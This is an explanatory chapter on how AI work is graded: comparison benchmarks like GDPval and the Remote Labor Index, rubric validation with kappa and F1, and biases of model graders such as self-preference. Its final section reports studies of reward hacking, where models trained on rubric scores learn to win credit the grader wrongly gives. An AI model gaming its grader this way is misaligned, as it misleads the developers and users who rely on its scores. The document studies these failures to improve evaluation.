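An evaluator doesn't have to compare all 105 pairs of fifteen models. Comparing A with B and B with C produces ratings that predict how A would do against C. This works only if quality can be measured on a single scale. Suppose three board members rank three reports in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, because one cares most about evidence, another about costs and the third about clarity. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The three reports would get equal ratings, which would hide the members' disagreement about what matters.

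### GDPval: professionals compare the work

OpenAI had experts compare deliverables for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), its benchmark of professional tasks. The benchmark covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total earnings among those that consist mostly of computer work, such as lawyers, financial managers and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable made by a professional.

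The researchers graded models on 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. People from each task's occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. Every model made three attempts at each task, and three people graded each attempt. That comes to 1,980 comparisons per model, which would take one person roughly a working year at more than an hour each.

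The grading was not perfectly blind, because some experts could have guessed which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes included its own name.

In 2025, the experts rated 47.6% of deliverables by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the professional's. OpenAI's win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5 in little more than a year. These models are now obsolete. Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks on newer ones, but it compares the models' deliverables with each other, not with the professionals' work. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so any of the three could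 be the best. An earlier version of the benchmark used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to choose the winners, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

These ratings can't show how today's models compare with professionals. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so Opus 5.5's rating of 1866 means only that it usually beats that model.

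### How much do the experts agree?

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the expert preferred the model's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert preferred the professional's. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two scores, so opposite preferences count as 0 and a tie paired with either preference counts as 0.5. Agreement was 71% between two experts and 66% between an automated grader and experts.

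Both figures are less impressive than they seem, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%. The automated grader, which runs on GPT-5, also agreed with the experts less when it judged the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favor their own output. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts and offers the automated grader as a cheaper option, not a full substitute.

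### Why deliverables lost

The experts also wrote down the reasons for their choices, which the researchers sorted into groups. The most common reason Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost was failure to follow the instructions. Gemini's and Grok's deliverables often lacked promised files or didn't use the reference data. GPT-5 had the fewest instruction-following failures and lost mainly because of formatting. Each loss got at most one label, so poor formatting may also have contributed to losses that weren't labeled as formatting failures.

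A further experiment shows how appearance can affect a comparison. The researchers gave GPT-5 a long prompt that told it to turn its files into images and inspect them before it finished. It did so in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also told GPT-5 to check for correctness, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain. A client would reasonably object to black squares, but a report on the pump market could win more comparisons through better formatting while its estimate of the approval time stayed wrong.

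Work that loses a comparison is often still usable. The researchers asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. The remaining half or so were acceptable but weaker. If the same proportions hold for all its losses, about four fifths of GPT-5's deliverables were usable, although its win rate was only 39%.

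GDPval's tasks are also easier to do well than real work. In one test, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average by removing details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

Someone who hires a freelancer mainly wants to know whether to accept the work or send it back. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies this standard to 240 projects, ranging from architecture and animation to data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5), and the median price was $200. The researchers left out projects that require teamwork or conversations with the client.

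Three evaluators judge each of the AI agent's deliverables. Each evaluator gets the client's brief, the input files, the professional's deliverable and the agent's, and decides whether a "reasonable client" would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The majority decides whether the project passes, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

The researchers had considered a rubric for each project and rejected the idea. In early trials, some deliverables met the criteria but fell short of professional standards, especially in design. A logo, for example, can have the right colors, size and file format and still be ugly.

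The evaluators explained their verdicts in writing, so comparison revealed some of the reasons for failure. In roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. Some had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. A program could have caught that error and most of the corrupted files without an expert.

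Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each verdict, which may be enough to reject an 8-second video but is little time to find a wrong dimension in a building plan. In the 2025 study, the researchers audited every AI deliverable that had passed, which should have caught some mistakes that favored the agents.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But almost all of the agents' work failed in 2025, and two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time, so the agreement rate is weak evidence that the evaluators could recognize acceptable work. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

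The Elo ratings mentioned earlier come from comparisons between pairs of agents, on a scale that sets the professionals' work at 1,000. The Elo formula doesn't fit the larger gap between agents and professionals well. Manus's rating of 509 predicts that it would match or beat the professional on 5.6% of projects, but its automation rate was 2.5%. The predictions for the other five agents in the main results were also too high. The automation rate is therefore a better guide to how often an agent's work is acceptable than an estimate based on its Elo rating.

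That rate has risen quickly. Manus had the best score in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by July 2026. On the leaderboard of 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. With 240 projects, chance could easily explain the gap between second and third place, but not Fable 5.2's lead.

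Better models account for only part of the rise. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page. By July, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticized the work until it approved the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this setup and credits the critic with better results. The gains are still real, because a company that uses these models could adopt the same setup.

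The July update also describes an agentic grader meant to replace the human evaluators. It opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers tuned its threshold on four older models so that its overall pass rate matched the human rate of about 3%. On newer models it passed far too much work, accepting 18.8% of Opus 4.8's deliverables, compared with 8.3% for people, and 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

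For one bathroom redesign, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of the room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A grader had to open the 3D file to catch the problem, and one who compared only the pictures might well have accepted the work.

### AA-Briefcase: both methods on the same work

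Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a benchmark of office work that combines scoring by criteria with comparison. Its 91 tasks come from four multi-week projects in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The agent has to find what it needs among nearly 2,000 files, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other, and then produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation.

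Each deliverable gets three kinds of grade:

| Grade | Method | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Pass or fail on each criterion | Instructions, requirements hidden in the files, correct evidence and conclusions |
| Analytical quality | Comparison with another model's deliverable | Thoroughness, rigor and support for the claims |
| Presentation | Comparison with another model's deliverable | Professional appearance |

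Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score and the highest rating for analysis at launch in June 2026, but it met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. Comparison alone would have shown that Fable 5 was the best model available, but not that nearly all of its deliverables lacked something the experts had asked for. Requiring every criterion to be met is a harsh measure, but partial scores were low too. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria.

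The strongest models most often failed by missing requirements, including some that were hidden in the files. If both deliverables in a comparison miss the same requirement, neither loses because of it, and the grader may not notice that anything is missing. Scoring by criteria catches the omission no matter how many models share it, provided whoever wrote the criteria knew about the requirement.

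Grading presentation separately also keeps a deliverable from earning credit for accuracy because it looks polished. Claude Opus 4.8 tied for first on presentation but was behind Fable 5 on the rubric and on analysis. These two models inspected images of their own files an average of 12 and 21 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once every ten tasks and scored lower on presentation.

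Artificial Analysis then merges the three grades into one Elo rating, which loses much of this information. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the current leaderboard, *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, with 1811. A company can't tell from that number alone whether Sonnet is ahead because its conclusions are right or because its slides look better.

### What a ranking leaves out

Three Claude models appear near the top of all three recent leaderboards. The Elo ratings are for each model at its highest effort setting.

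| Model | Remote Labor Index, projects completed | AA-Briefcase v1.1, Elo | GDPval-AA v2.1, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 1781 | 1830 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 1796 | 1866 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 1669 | 1767 |

Fable 5.2 completes nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5 but has slightly lower Elo ratings. The table shows that an Elo rating is a poor guide to how many deliverables a client could use. A model can stay in first place while its work goes from useless to excellent, as long as its rivals improve at the same pace. The tasks, graders and budgets all differ between the two methods, so the table doesn't show that they would disagree about the same work.

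Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work illustrate the same problem. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's index of general capability. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

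Comparing the AI's work with a professional's deliverable, as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do, reduces this problem because the professional's work is a fixed standard. But somebody has to produce that work for every task, and a weak professional deliverable sets the standard too low. To grade one AI report on whether to enter a new country, a company would have to commission the same report from a consultant, and would then have little need for the AI's version.

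Scoring by criteria also costs less when an evaluator expects to test many models. An expert writes the rubric once, and a model grader can apply it to each new deliverable. GDPval's method requires another 1,980 expert comparisons for each new model. If a company only has to choose between two drafts, paying an expert to compare them for an hour is much cheaper than creating a rubric that nobody will use again.

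The two methods overlap in practice. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that GDPval's task writers also wrote detailed rubrics to make the grading more consistent. A grader comparing two reports still has some idea of what matters, even if it isn't written down.

It makes sense for the pump company to apply the gating criteria before comparing reports. If two reports pass, someone who knows the decision can compare them and write down why one is better. Suppose one is better because it explains how patients will get replacement parts, which no criterion mentions. The company can then ask whether every such report needs that explanation and, if so, add a criterion for it. If neither report passes, the company should send both back, because a comparison would pick a winner even though neither is acceptable.

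## How can a rubric and its grader be validated?

Before the insulin-pump company relies on a score, it needs to know three separate things: whether graders agree on the verdicts, whether the rubric covers what matters, and whether a high score predicts what the board cares about, such as a decision that it won't soon have to reverse. Any two graders would agree on whether the report has at least 40 pages, for example, but a criterion requiring that length wouldn't help the board judge whether the advice is good.

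*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same work agree. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the intended quality, and it includes both coverage and prediction.

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the way people interpret and use a score rather than to the test itself. The same rubric could be good enough for choosing which draft to read first but not nearly good enough for deciding whether to commit money. Michael Kane, another testing specialist, proposed treating validation as an argument in which the evaluator states what the score is supposed to show, lists the assumptions that lead from the score to that conclusion, and looks for evidence on the doubtful ones. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this kind of thinking to computer systems in 2021. *sudo L7* cites them for the principle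 that a score supports a conclusion only if there is evidence that it measures the quality it is meant to measure.

The pump report scored 17 out of 17. Concluding from this that the board can act on its advice assumes that the grader read the report correctly, that another competent grader would have given the same verdicts, that no important criterion is missing, and that reports with high scores lead to better decisions. Benchmark makers have mostly tested whether graders agree, which is the easiest of these assumptions to test.

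### Measuring agreement

As with the Remote Labor Index, a high percentage of agreement can mean little when nearly every verdict is the same. *Cohen's κ* (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of verdicts on which two raters agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own pass rate but gave verdicts at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

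Take two pairs of raters who both agree on 85% of verdicts:

| | Each rater passes 50% | Each rater passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement, *pₒ* | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement, *pₑ* | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 |
| κ | 0.35/0.50 = 0.70 | 0.03/0.18 = 0.17 |

The second κ is so low because the lenient raters rarely fail the same items. Each fails 20 out of 200, but only 5 of those are the same. When one of them finds a fault, the other agrees a quarter of the time. The stricter raters each fail 100 and have 85 of those in common. A company that uses a rubric to catch faults should therefore ask for the pass rates along with the percentage agreement. A low κ isn't always the graders' fault, though. If nearly all the work is good, there are few failures to agree on, and disagreement over a couple of borderline cases can pull κ down.

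*Macro-F1* is another common measure. For one kind of verdict, such as "not met", *precision* is the share of the grader's "not met" verdicts that the expert shares, and *recall* is the share of the expert's "not met" verdicts that the grader also gives. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 for each kind of verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. If an expert marks 90% of criteria "met" and a grader marks all of them "met", they agree 90% of the time. But the grader's F1 is 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.47.

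Errors also compound across gates, as they did across the long rubrics of *MBABench-2.0*. *sudo L7* has about six gates per task. If a grader independently errs on 15% of verdicts, a flawless attempt clears all six gates with probability 0.85⁶, or 38%, while an attempt with one real fault passes 7% of the time. The errors would mostly fail good work, so a low pass rate could be due as much to the grader as to the agent. With an error rate of 2%, the flawless attempt would pass 89% of the time.

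A grader that agrees with an expert on 85% of verdicts may err on fewer than 15%, since the expert may be wrong in some of the disagreements. Errors also tend to cluster on the same difficult criteria. If every *sudo L7* task had six gates and its grader erred as in the example, no model could expect to pass more than 38% of attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 passes 52.2%, so although the number of gates varies between tasks, the grader's errors are probably rarer or more clustered than the example assumes.

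### How closely do model graders match experts?

Several benchmarks have had two or more experts grade the same work, so that the experts' agreement with each other serves as a standard for the model graders. One of the largest such studies is in *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial research reports. Three analysts, each with about ten years of experience, judged 4,052 pairs of a criterion and a report.

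| Study | Work graded twice | Model graders and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sudo L7* | 293 verdicts on five tasks | 85–86% agreement | 85% agreement |
| *PRBench* | Answers to 101 finance and law questions | κ of 0.54 to 0.61 | κ of 0.59 |
| Luan and colleagues | 4,052 verdicts on financial reports | Mean κ of 0.69 | Mean κ of 0.62 |

In all three studies, most model graders match an expert about as well as another expert does, and in the financial study they do slightly better. This may be because experts occasionally make mistakes when checking long reports, and different experts make them in different places. A grader that makes fewer mistakes would then match each expert more often than the experts match each other.

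This helps anyone who can't afford experts, but the standard is modest. If two raters each pass half the criteria, a κ of 0.6 means they disagree on one verdict in five, so a borderline report could pass or fail depending on which expert or model graded it.

The *sudo L7* study also has weaknesses that aren't visible in its headline figure. Engineers labelled attempts at 14 tasks, and a second engineer labelled the attempts at five of those tasks again without seeing the first engineer's labels. But when all three model graders agreed, both engineers saw the verdict before confirming or overturning it, which probably raised every figure in the table's first row. The study reports percentages, not κ, so its 85% could come from either situation in the worked example. The three models in the table don't include GPT-6 Sol, which grades the actual leaderboard. Surge AI chose it after judging it,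 in an internal comparison, to be on par with the strongest graders at a much lower price.

The engineers also said which of two attempts at the same task they preferred. The second engineer agreed with the first on 14 of 15 pairs. Gemini 4 Argon also agreed with the first engineer on 14, Claude Fable 5.1 on 13 and GPT-6 Astra on only 9, although Astra had matched that engineer on 86% of individual criteria. With only 15 pairs, Astra's true rate of agreement could be from 32% to 84%, so its low result may be due to chance. But a grader can also get most criteria right and misjudge the few that decide which attempt is better.

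*ResearchRubrics* reports lower agreement between model graders and human annotators when partial credit is allowed. Three model graders reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 against the annotators when each criterion was either met or not met, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also answer "partially satisfied". Some of this drop comes from having more options, because guessing among equally common verdicts scores about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three. People also differ on how much is enough for half a mark, which probably explains some of the drop too. Partial credit did not change the ranking of the three research systems.

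The wording of criteria also affects agreement. In *ResearchRubrics*, adding a short example to each criterion, such as the name of a relevant policy, raised agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples lowered agreement by about 20 points.

Model graders can also agree with each other on a ranking more than they agree with experts. In *LEXRUBRIC*, a benchmark of Chinese legal questions (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), three legal experts graded six models' answers to 50 questions. The main model grader had a κ of 0.59 with the experts and, on average, put 90% of the pairs of models in the same order as an expert did. Three other model graders put about 99% of pairs in the same order as the main one. The 99% figure is inflated because it covers 18 models, some of them so weak that anyone would put them last. Six models make only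 15 pairs, so 90% amounts to one or two reversals per expert. Even so, the agreement between model graders is little evidence that lawyers would accept the ranking.

### When models agree with each other

Agreement among models is easy to check, so several groups have used it to decide which criteria to keep. Luan and colleagues started with 104 questions people had asked a financial research service. They collected reports from ten products and had language models write 14,450 candidate criteria. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview then judged every criterion on all ten reports for its question. The researchers kept only the 3,687 criteria (25.5%) on which the three models agreed for every report.

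The study with the analysts was meant to justify this filter. The three models were unanimous in 3,436 of the 4,052 cases, and the three analysts were also unanimous in 2,867 of those. In these 2,867 cases, the models and the analysts gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. That figure excludes every case in which either group was divided. Across all the cases, the majority verdicts matched 90.4% of the time, with a κ of 0.81, which is still good agreement.

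A second filter removed another 1,087 criteria on which every report received the same majority verdict. Every report met all but 31 of these. With the remaining 2,600 criteria, the products ranked in the same order as before, but their scores were further apart.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026) seems to contradict the idea that consensus is a good guide. The researchers tried to make a rubric clearer without human labels. They split the instructions for each quality into separate clauses, found the ones five model graders disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. As a control, they had it rewrite the same number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

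They measured agreement among the five graders with Krippendorff's α, which works like κ but handles more than two raters and ordered scales. On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, α rose from 0.58 to 0.65 after the contested clauses were rewritten but stayed at 0.57 in the control condition, so the graders had evidently found the unclear clauses. But the correlation between their ratings and the experts' barely changed, from 0.501 to 0.494, and the uncertainty range for that difference includes both a small loss and a small gain. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

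Their explanation is that if a clause has two possible readings, a rewrite can make all the graders use the same one, but the graders' output doesn't show which reading the experts had in mind. They suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

The two studies are compatible because Luan and colleagues selected criteria, while the other researchers rewrote them. A criterion such as "the report gives the company's 2025 revenue" will be selected because everyone already reads it the same way. Rewriting a clause about whether a summary is coherent can make models interpret it the same way without making experts agree on its meaning.

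*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The study compared 42 model graders with people on two benchmarks in eight Indian languages. On subjective rubrics, the models agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with each other. Most of that gap closed on the one rubric with a verifiable answer. Combining several models didn't help on the subjective rubrics, because the combination moved towards what the models had in common instead of towards the human ratings.

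### Does the filter remove the strategic criteria?

Keeping only the criteria on which graders easily agree could leave a rubric that checks figures and headings but not judgment. Luan and colleagues found some support for this concern when they had one model grade the same reports three times. Its verdicts changed at least once for 10.0% of the criteria about insight, compared with 6.9% of those about following instructions.

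The difference is small for a single report, but the filter requires agreement on ten. If verdicts changed independently at these rates, 35% of the insight criteria would get through ten reports without a change, compared with 49% of the instruction criteria. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real filter compares three models instead of three runs of one. They suggest that the filter removes a larger share of the insight criteria, but not all of them. The published filtering figures don't break down the surviving criteria by dimension, so the actual loss is unknown.

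The rule is also so strict that we can conclude little about a criterion that fails it. The models were unanimous in 85% of individual cases. At that rate, a criterion would pass all ten independent cases only 19% of the time, even though most people would consider it fairly clear.

*CalibratedRubric* (2026) scores each criterion by how often model graders agree on it and drops those with low scores. On JudgmentBench, a set of mostly high-risk cases, this raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 but reduced coverage. The increase is hard to interpret, because dropping criteria that are hard to grade would also raise agreement. On the same cases, a criterion's agreement score correlated at only 0.13 with how well models matched people on it, compared with nearly 0.6 on two other sets of cases. The filter therefore works least well on high-stakes cases like these.

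In the insulin-pump rubric, "the recommendation follows from the analysis" is probably the hardest criterion to agree on, and it is also a gate. A filter that removes criteria with low agreement might drop it, leaving the board with a very reliable score that covers only sourcing and arithmetic. The company should keep the criterion and pay for a second opinion whenever a report is borderline. It can also add a note with an example of a report that would fail. Dropping a contested criterion makes more sense when nobody can say what decision would change if a report failed it.

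### Biases that agreement can hide

Graders who share a bias will agree with each other, so high agreement won't expose it. For example, model graders in *CalibratedRubric* were more lenient than people, marking between 55.6% and 62.9% of the criteria on JudgmentBench as met, while people marked 47.1%. Leniency may not change a ranking if it affects all the models being graded equally. It is more serious for a company that wants to know whether one report is good enough, because a lenient grader will pass bad reports.

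Models may also favour their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias even when models graded by separate criteria on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Graders from the Gemma family tended to overrate other Gemma models, and Gemma-4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama models showed no strong preference of this kind. The bias was relatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

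By contrast, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no bias towards length or towards a grader's own model family when models graded exam answers. Small, cheap graders gave the same scores as expensive ones, and the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the graders agreed less. But nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the exam's official answer. Strategic reports have no official answer, so the HealthBench result is probably the better guide for them.

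*sudo L7* has a conflict of this kind, since OpenAI makes both its grader and two of the models on its leaderboard. Bias toward OpenAI's models can't explain the top three places, which all went to Claude models. It could still have affected the next three, where Claude Fable 5.1 ranks between two OpenAI models and all three scores are within 3 points of each other.

Length is harder to judge because longer reports may contain more useful information. In *PRBench*, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about as well on finance questions as several models that wrote much longer answers, and some of the longest answers were nearly twice the length of the best ones, so padding alone evidently doesn't lead to a top score there. *ResearchRubrics* found a correlation between length and score, but points out that explaining it would require an experiment that changes a report's length while keeping its information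 the same.

### A validation procedure

The steps below are ordered roughly from those a company can take before it grades anything to those that take months. For each step, the last column lists published examples that include at least part of it.

| Step | What it can reveal | Published examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert review of coverage | Missing, wrong or irrelevant criteria | *PRBench*, *ResearchRubrics* |
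| 2. Double labelling | Verdicts that depend on who gives them | *sudo L7*, *PRBench*, Luan and colleagues |
| 3. Work with planted defects | Faults that the grader overlooks | EverydayBench, FrontierCode |
| 4. Ordering against expert preference | Scores that don't reflect overall quality | *sudo L7*, Chen and colleagues, DEER |
| 5. Repeated grading | Verdicts that change by chance | EverydayBench, Luan and colleagues, *Agreement Without Alignment* |
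| 6. Tests for length and self-preference bias | Credit for things that shouldn't count | Luan and colleagues for self-preference, *PRBench* for length |
| 7. Comparison with later use | Scores that don't predict usefulness | None of these |

**Expert review of coverage.** In *PRBench*, an independent expert reviewed each criterion and judged 93.9% of them valid. This is good evidence that few criteria are wrong, but weaker evidence that the list is complete, because an expert checking one item at a time has little reason to look for missing ones. To find missing criteria, the pump company could ask a second expert to list, before seeing the rubric, what would make them reject a market-entry report. Anything on that list without a matching criterion needs discussion. Programs can also find some faults. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes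 RIFT, a method that sorts eight kinds of failure into problems of reliability, content and consequences. Its automatic signals reached an F1 of up to 0.86 against experts' annotations.

Two people who understand the decision should grade the same reports without seeing each other's verdicts or the model's (double labelling). The company should calculate κ separately for each gating criterion, because good agreement about headings can hide poor agreement about the recommendation. It should also count separately how often the model fails good work and how often it passes bad work.

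Adding reports to a validation study narrows the margin of error more than adding criteria does. The *sudo L7* study reported a margin of 7 points on its 85% figure. If its 293 verdicts had been independent, the margin would have been about 4 points. It was presumably wider because verdicts on the same attempt or task tend to be right or wrong together. Validation doesn't have to be expensive. Chen and colleagues paid three experts about $221 in total to grade answers to 50 legal questions, although a long report would take far more time to grade than a legal answer.

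Planted defects test whether a grader catches known errors. Someone takes a good report and damages it in a specific way, for example by changing an approval time from 30 months to 12 or by making the summary contradict the analysis. The grader should fail the criterion concerned, and its verdicts on the other criteria should not change. It should also grade the undamaged original, since a grader that fails everything would catch every planted defect.

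Someone other than the rubric's author should choose which defects to plant, because the author will tend to pick faults that the criteria already cover. Adding a valid but unusual report also tests whether the criteria unfairly penalize good work. FrontierCode's task writers did this with code.

Even a few simple cases can expose a grader's errors. Before its main experiment, *Agreement Without Alignment* gave each grader 30 invented examples, half of them clearly good and half clearly bad. One criterion required that a response ask the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response made up of follow-up questions broke this rule, but then marked the criterion as met. It had apparently confused "the fault is present" with "the criterion is met". The same mistake can affect any negatively worded criterion, and positive wording would often prevent it.

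To validate the rubric and its grader, the company can have experts compare whole reports without using the rubric, then check whether the higher score usually goes to the report they prefer. If it doesn't, a criterion may be missing or the weights may be wrong. The 15 pairs in *sudo L7* are too few for this check. Even with 100 independent pairs and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

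Preferences are also an imperfect standard, because experts in GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time. When an expert and the rubric disagree, the expert's written reasons may point to a missing criterion. But if the expert preferred a report for its charts, the company may decide the rubric was right.

Where experts are scarce, an evaluator can check whether a rubric correctly ranks models of known strength. Chen and colleagues had three Qwen3 models of very different sizes answer 872 legal questions, and flagged any rubric that scored a smaller model clearly above a larger one or didn't separate the models. AI tools proposed repairs and legal experts confirmed them. The researchers then dropped the questions that still didn't separate the models, which left 649. This method finds many faulty criteria with little expert work. But larger models also tend to write more fluently,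 so a rubric that rewards fluency would pass the test.

**Repeated grading** tests whether a grader reaches the same verdicts when it judges the same report several times. In Luan and colleagues' test, 91% of verdicts stayed the same over three runs, even though the model judged around a hundred criteria at once. Consistency varies a lot between graders. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, two runs of GPT-6 Luna gave different ratings to a summary about a quarter of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5, set to minimize randomness, did so about 2% of the time. Haiku was also the model that marked the follow-up questions as acceptable, so a grader can be consistent and still be wrong. If a gate's verdict changes between runs, the company can use the majority verdict from three runs or have a person decide.

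**Tests for bias.** To test for length bias, the company can pad a report with accurate but useless background and grade it again. The score shouldn't rise, and it should fall if the rubric has a criterion about concision. To test for self-preference, the company can grade the same reports with models from different developers and check whether each model favours reports from its own family more than human graders do.

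Luan and colleagues recalculated their ranking without each of the three graders in turn, and it hardly changed. Google's product stayed in third place without the Gemini grader, and ChatGPT fell one place without the GPT grader only because it had been almost tied with Qwen. This suggests that graders favoring their own companies' products did not distort the ranking much. The test can't rule out a bias that all three graders share, such as a bias toward the way language models write.

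**Comparison with later use.** The company keeps every verdict and records what later happened to each report. Within weeks, rather than the years it may take to see the outcome of the strategy, it can know how many hours the staff spent on corrections, whether the board asked for more analysis and whether the regulator confirmed the approval time. If reports that met the criterion on alternatives needed as much rework as those that didn't, either the criterion or the way the grader applies it needs review.

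The company will use only the reports that passed, so it never finds out whether the rejected ones would have been useful. It could ask a member of staff who doesn't know the scores to work through a few rejected reports as if the board had accepted them. This takes some time but risks no money on the advice.

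## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric?

A rubric that passes every validation test can still fail once a developer trains a model on its scores. Nobody wrote the validation reports to exploit the rubric, but training favors anything that raises the score. This can lead to *reward hacking*, where the model raises its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure.

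### From verdicts to a reward

An early statement of the method is *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning had already worked well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to extend it to open questions. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, often 8 or 16.
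2. A model grader judges each answer on every criterion in that request's rubric.
3. A rule, usually the weighted average, turns each answer's verdicts into one score, called the *reward*.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that answers that scored above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely.

The experiments below on reward hacking and its remedies all use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives answer *i*, with reward *Rᵢ*, the advantage

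*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training moves the model towards the best answer and away from the worst. If the grader wrongly gives the worst answer 0.7, the average rises to 0.675, and training will encourage the worst answer because its score is now above average.

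### When the grader is fooled

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems. The grader may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria while the rubric omits something that matters.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one training run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, but its verdicts were not used in training. On the original model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical and 76% of science rubric criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

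Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to mark as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. The share also rose by about 25 points for two larger Qwen models trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest model.

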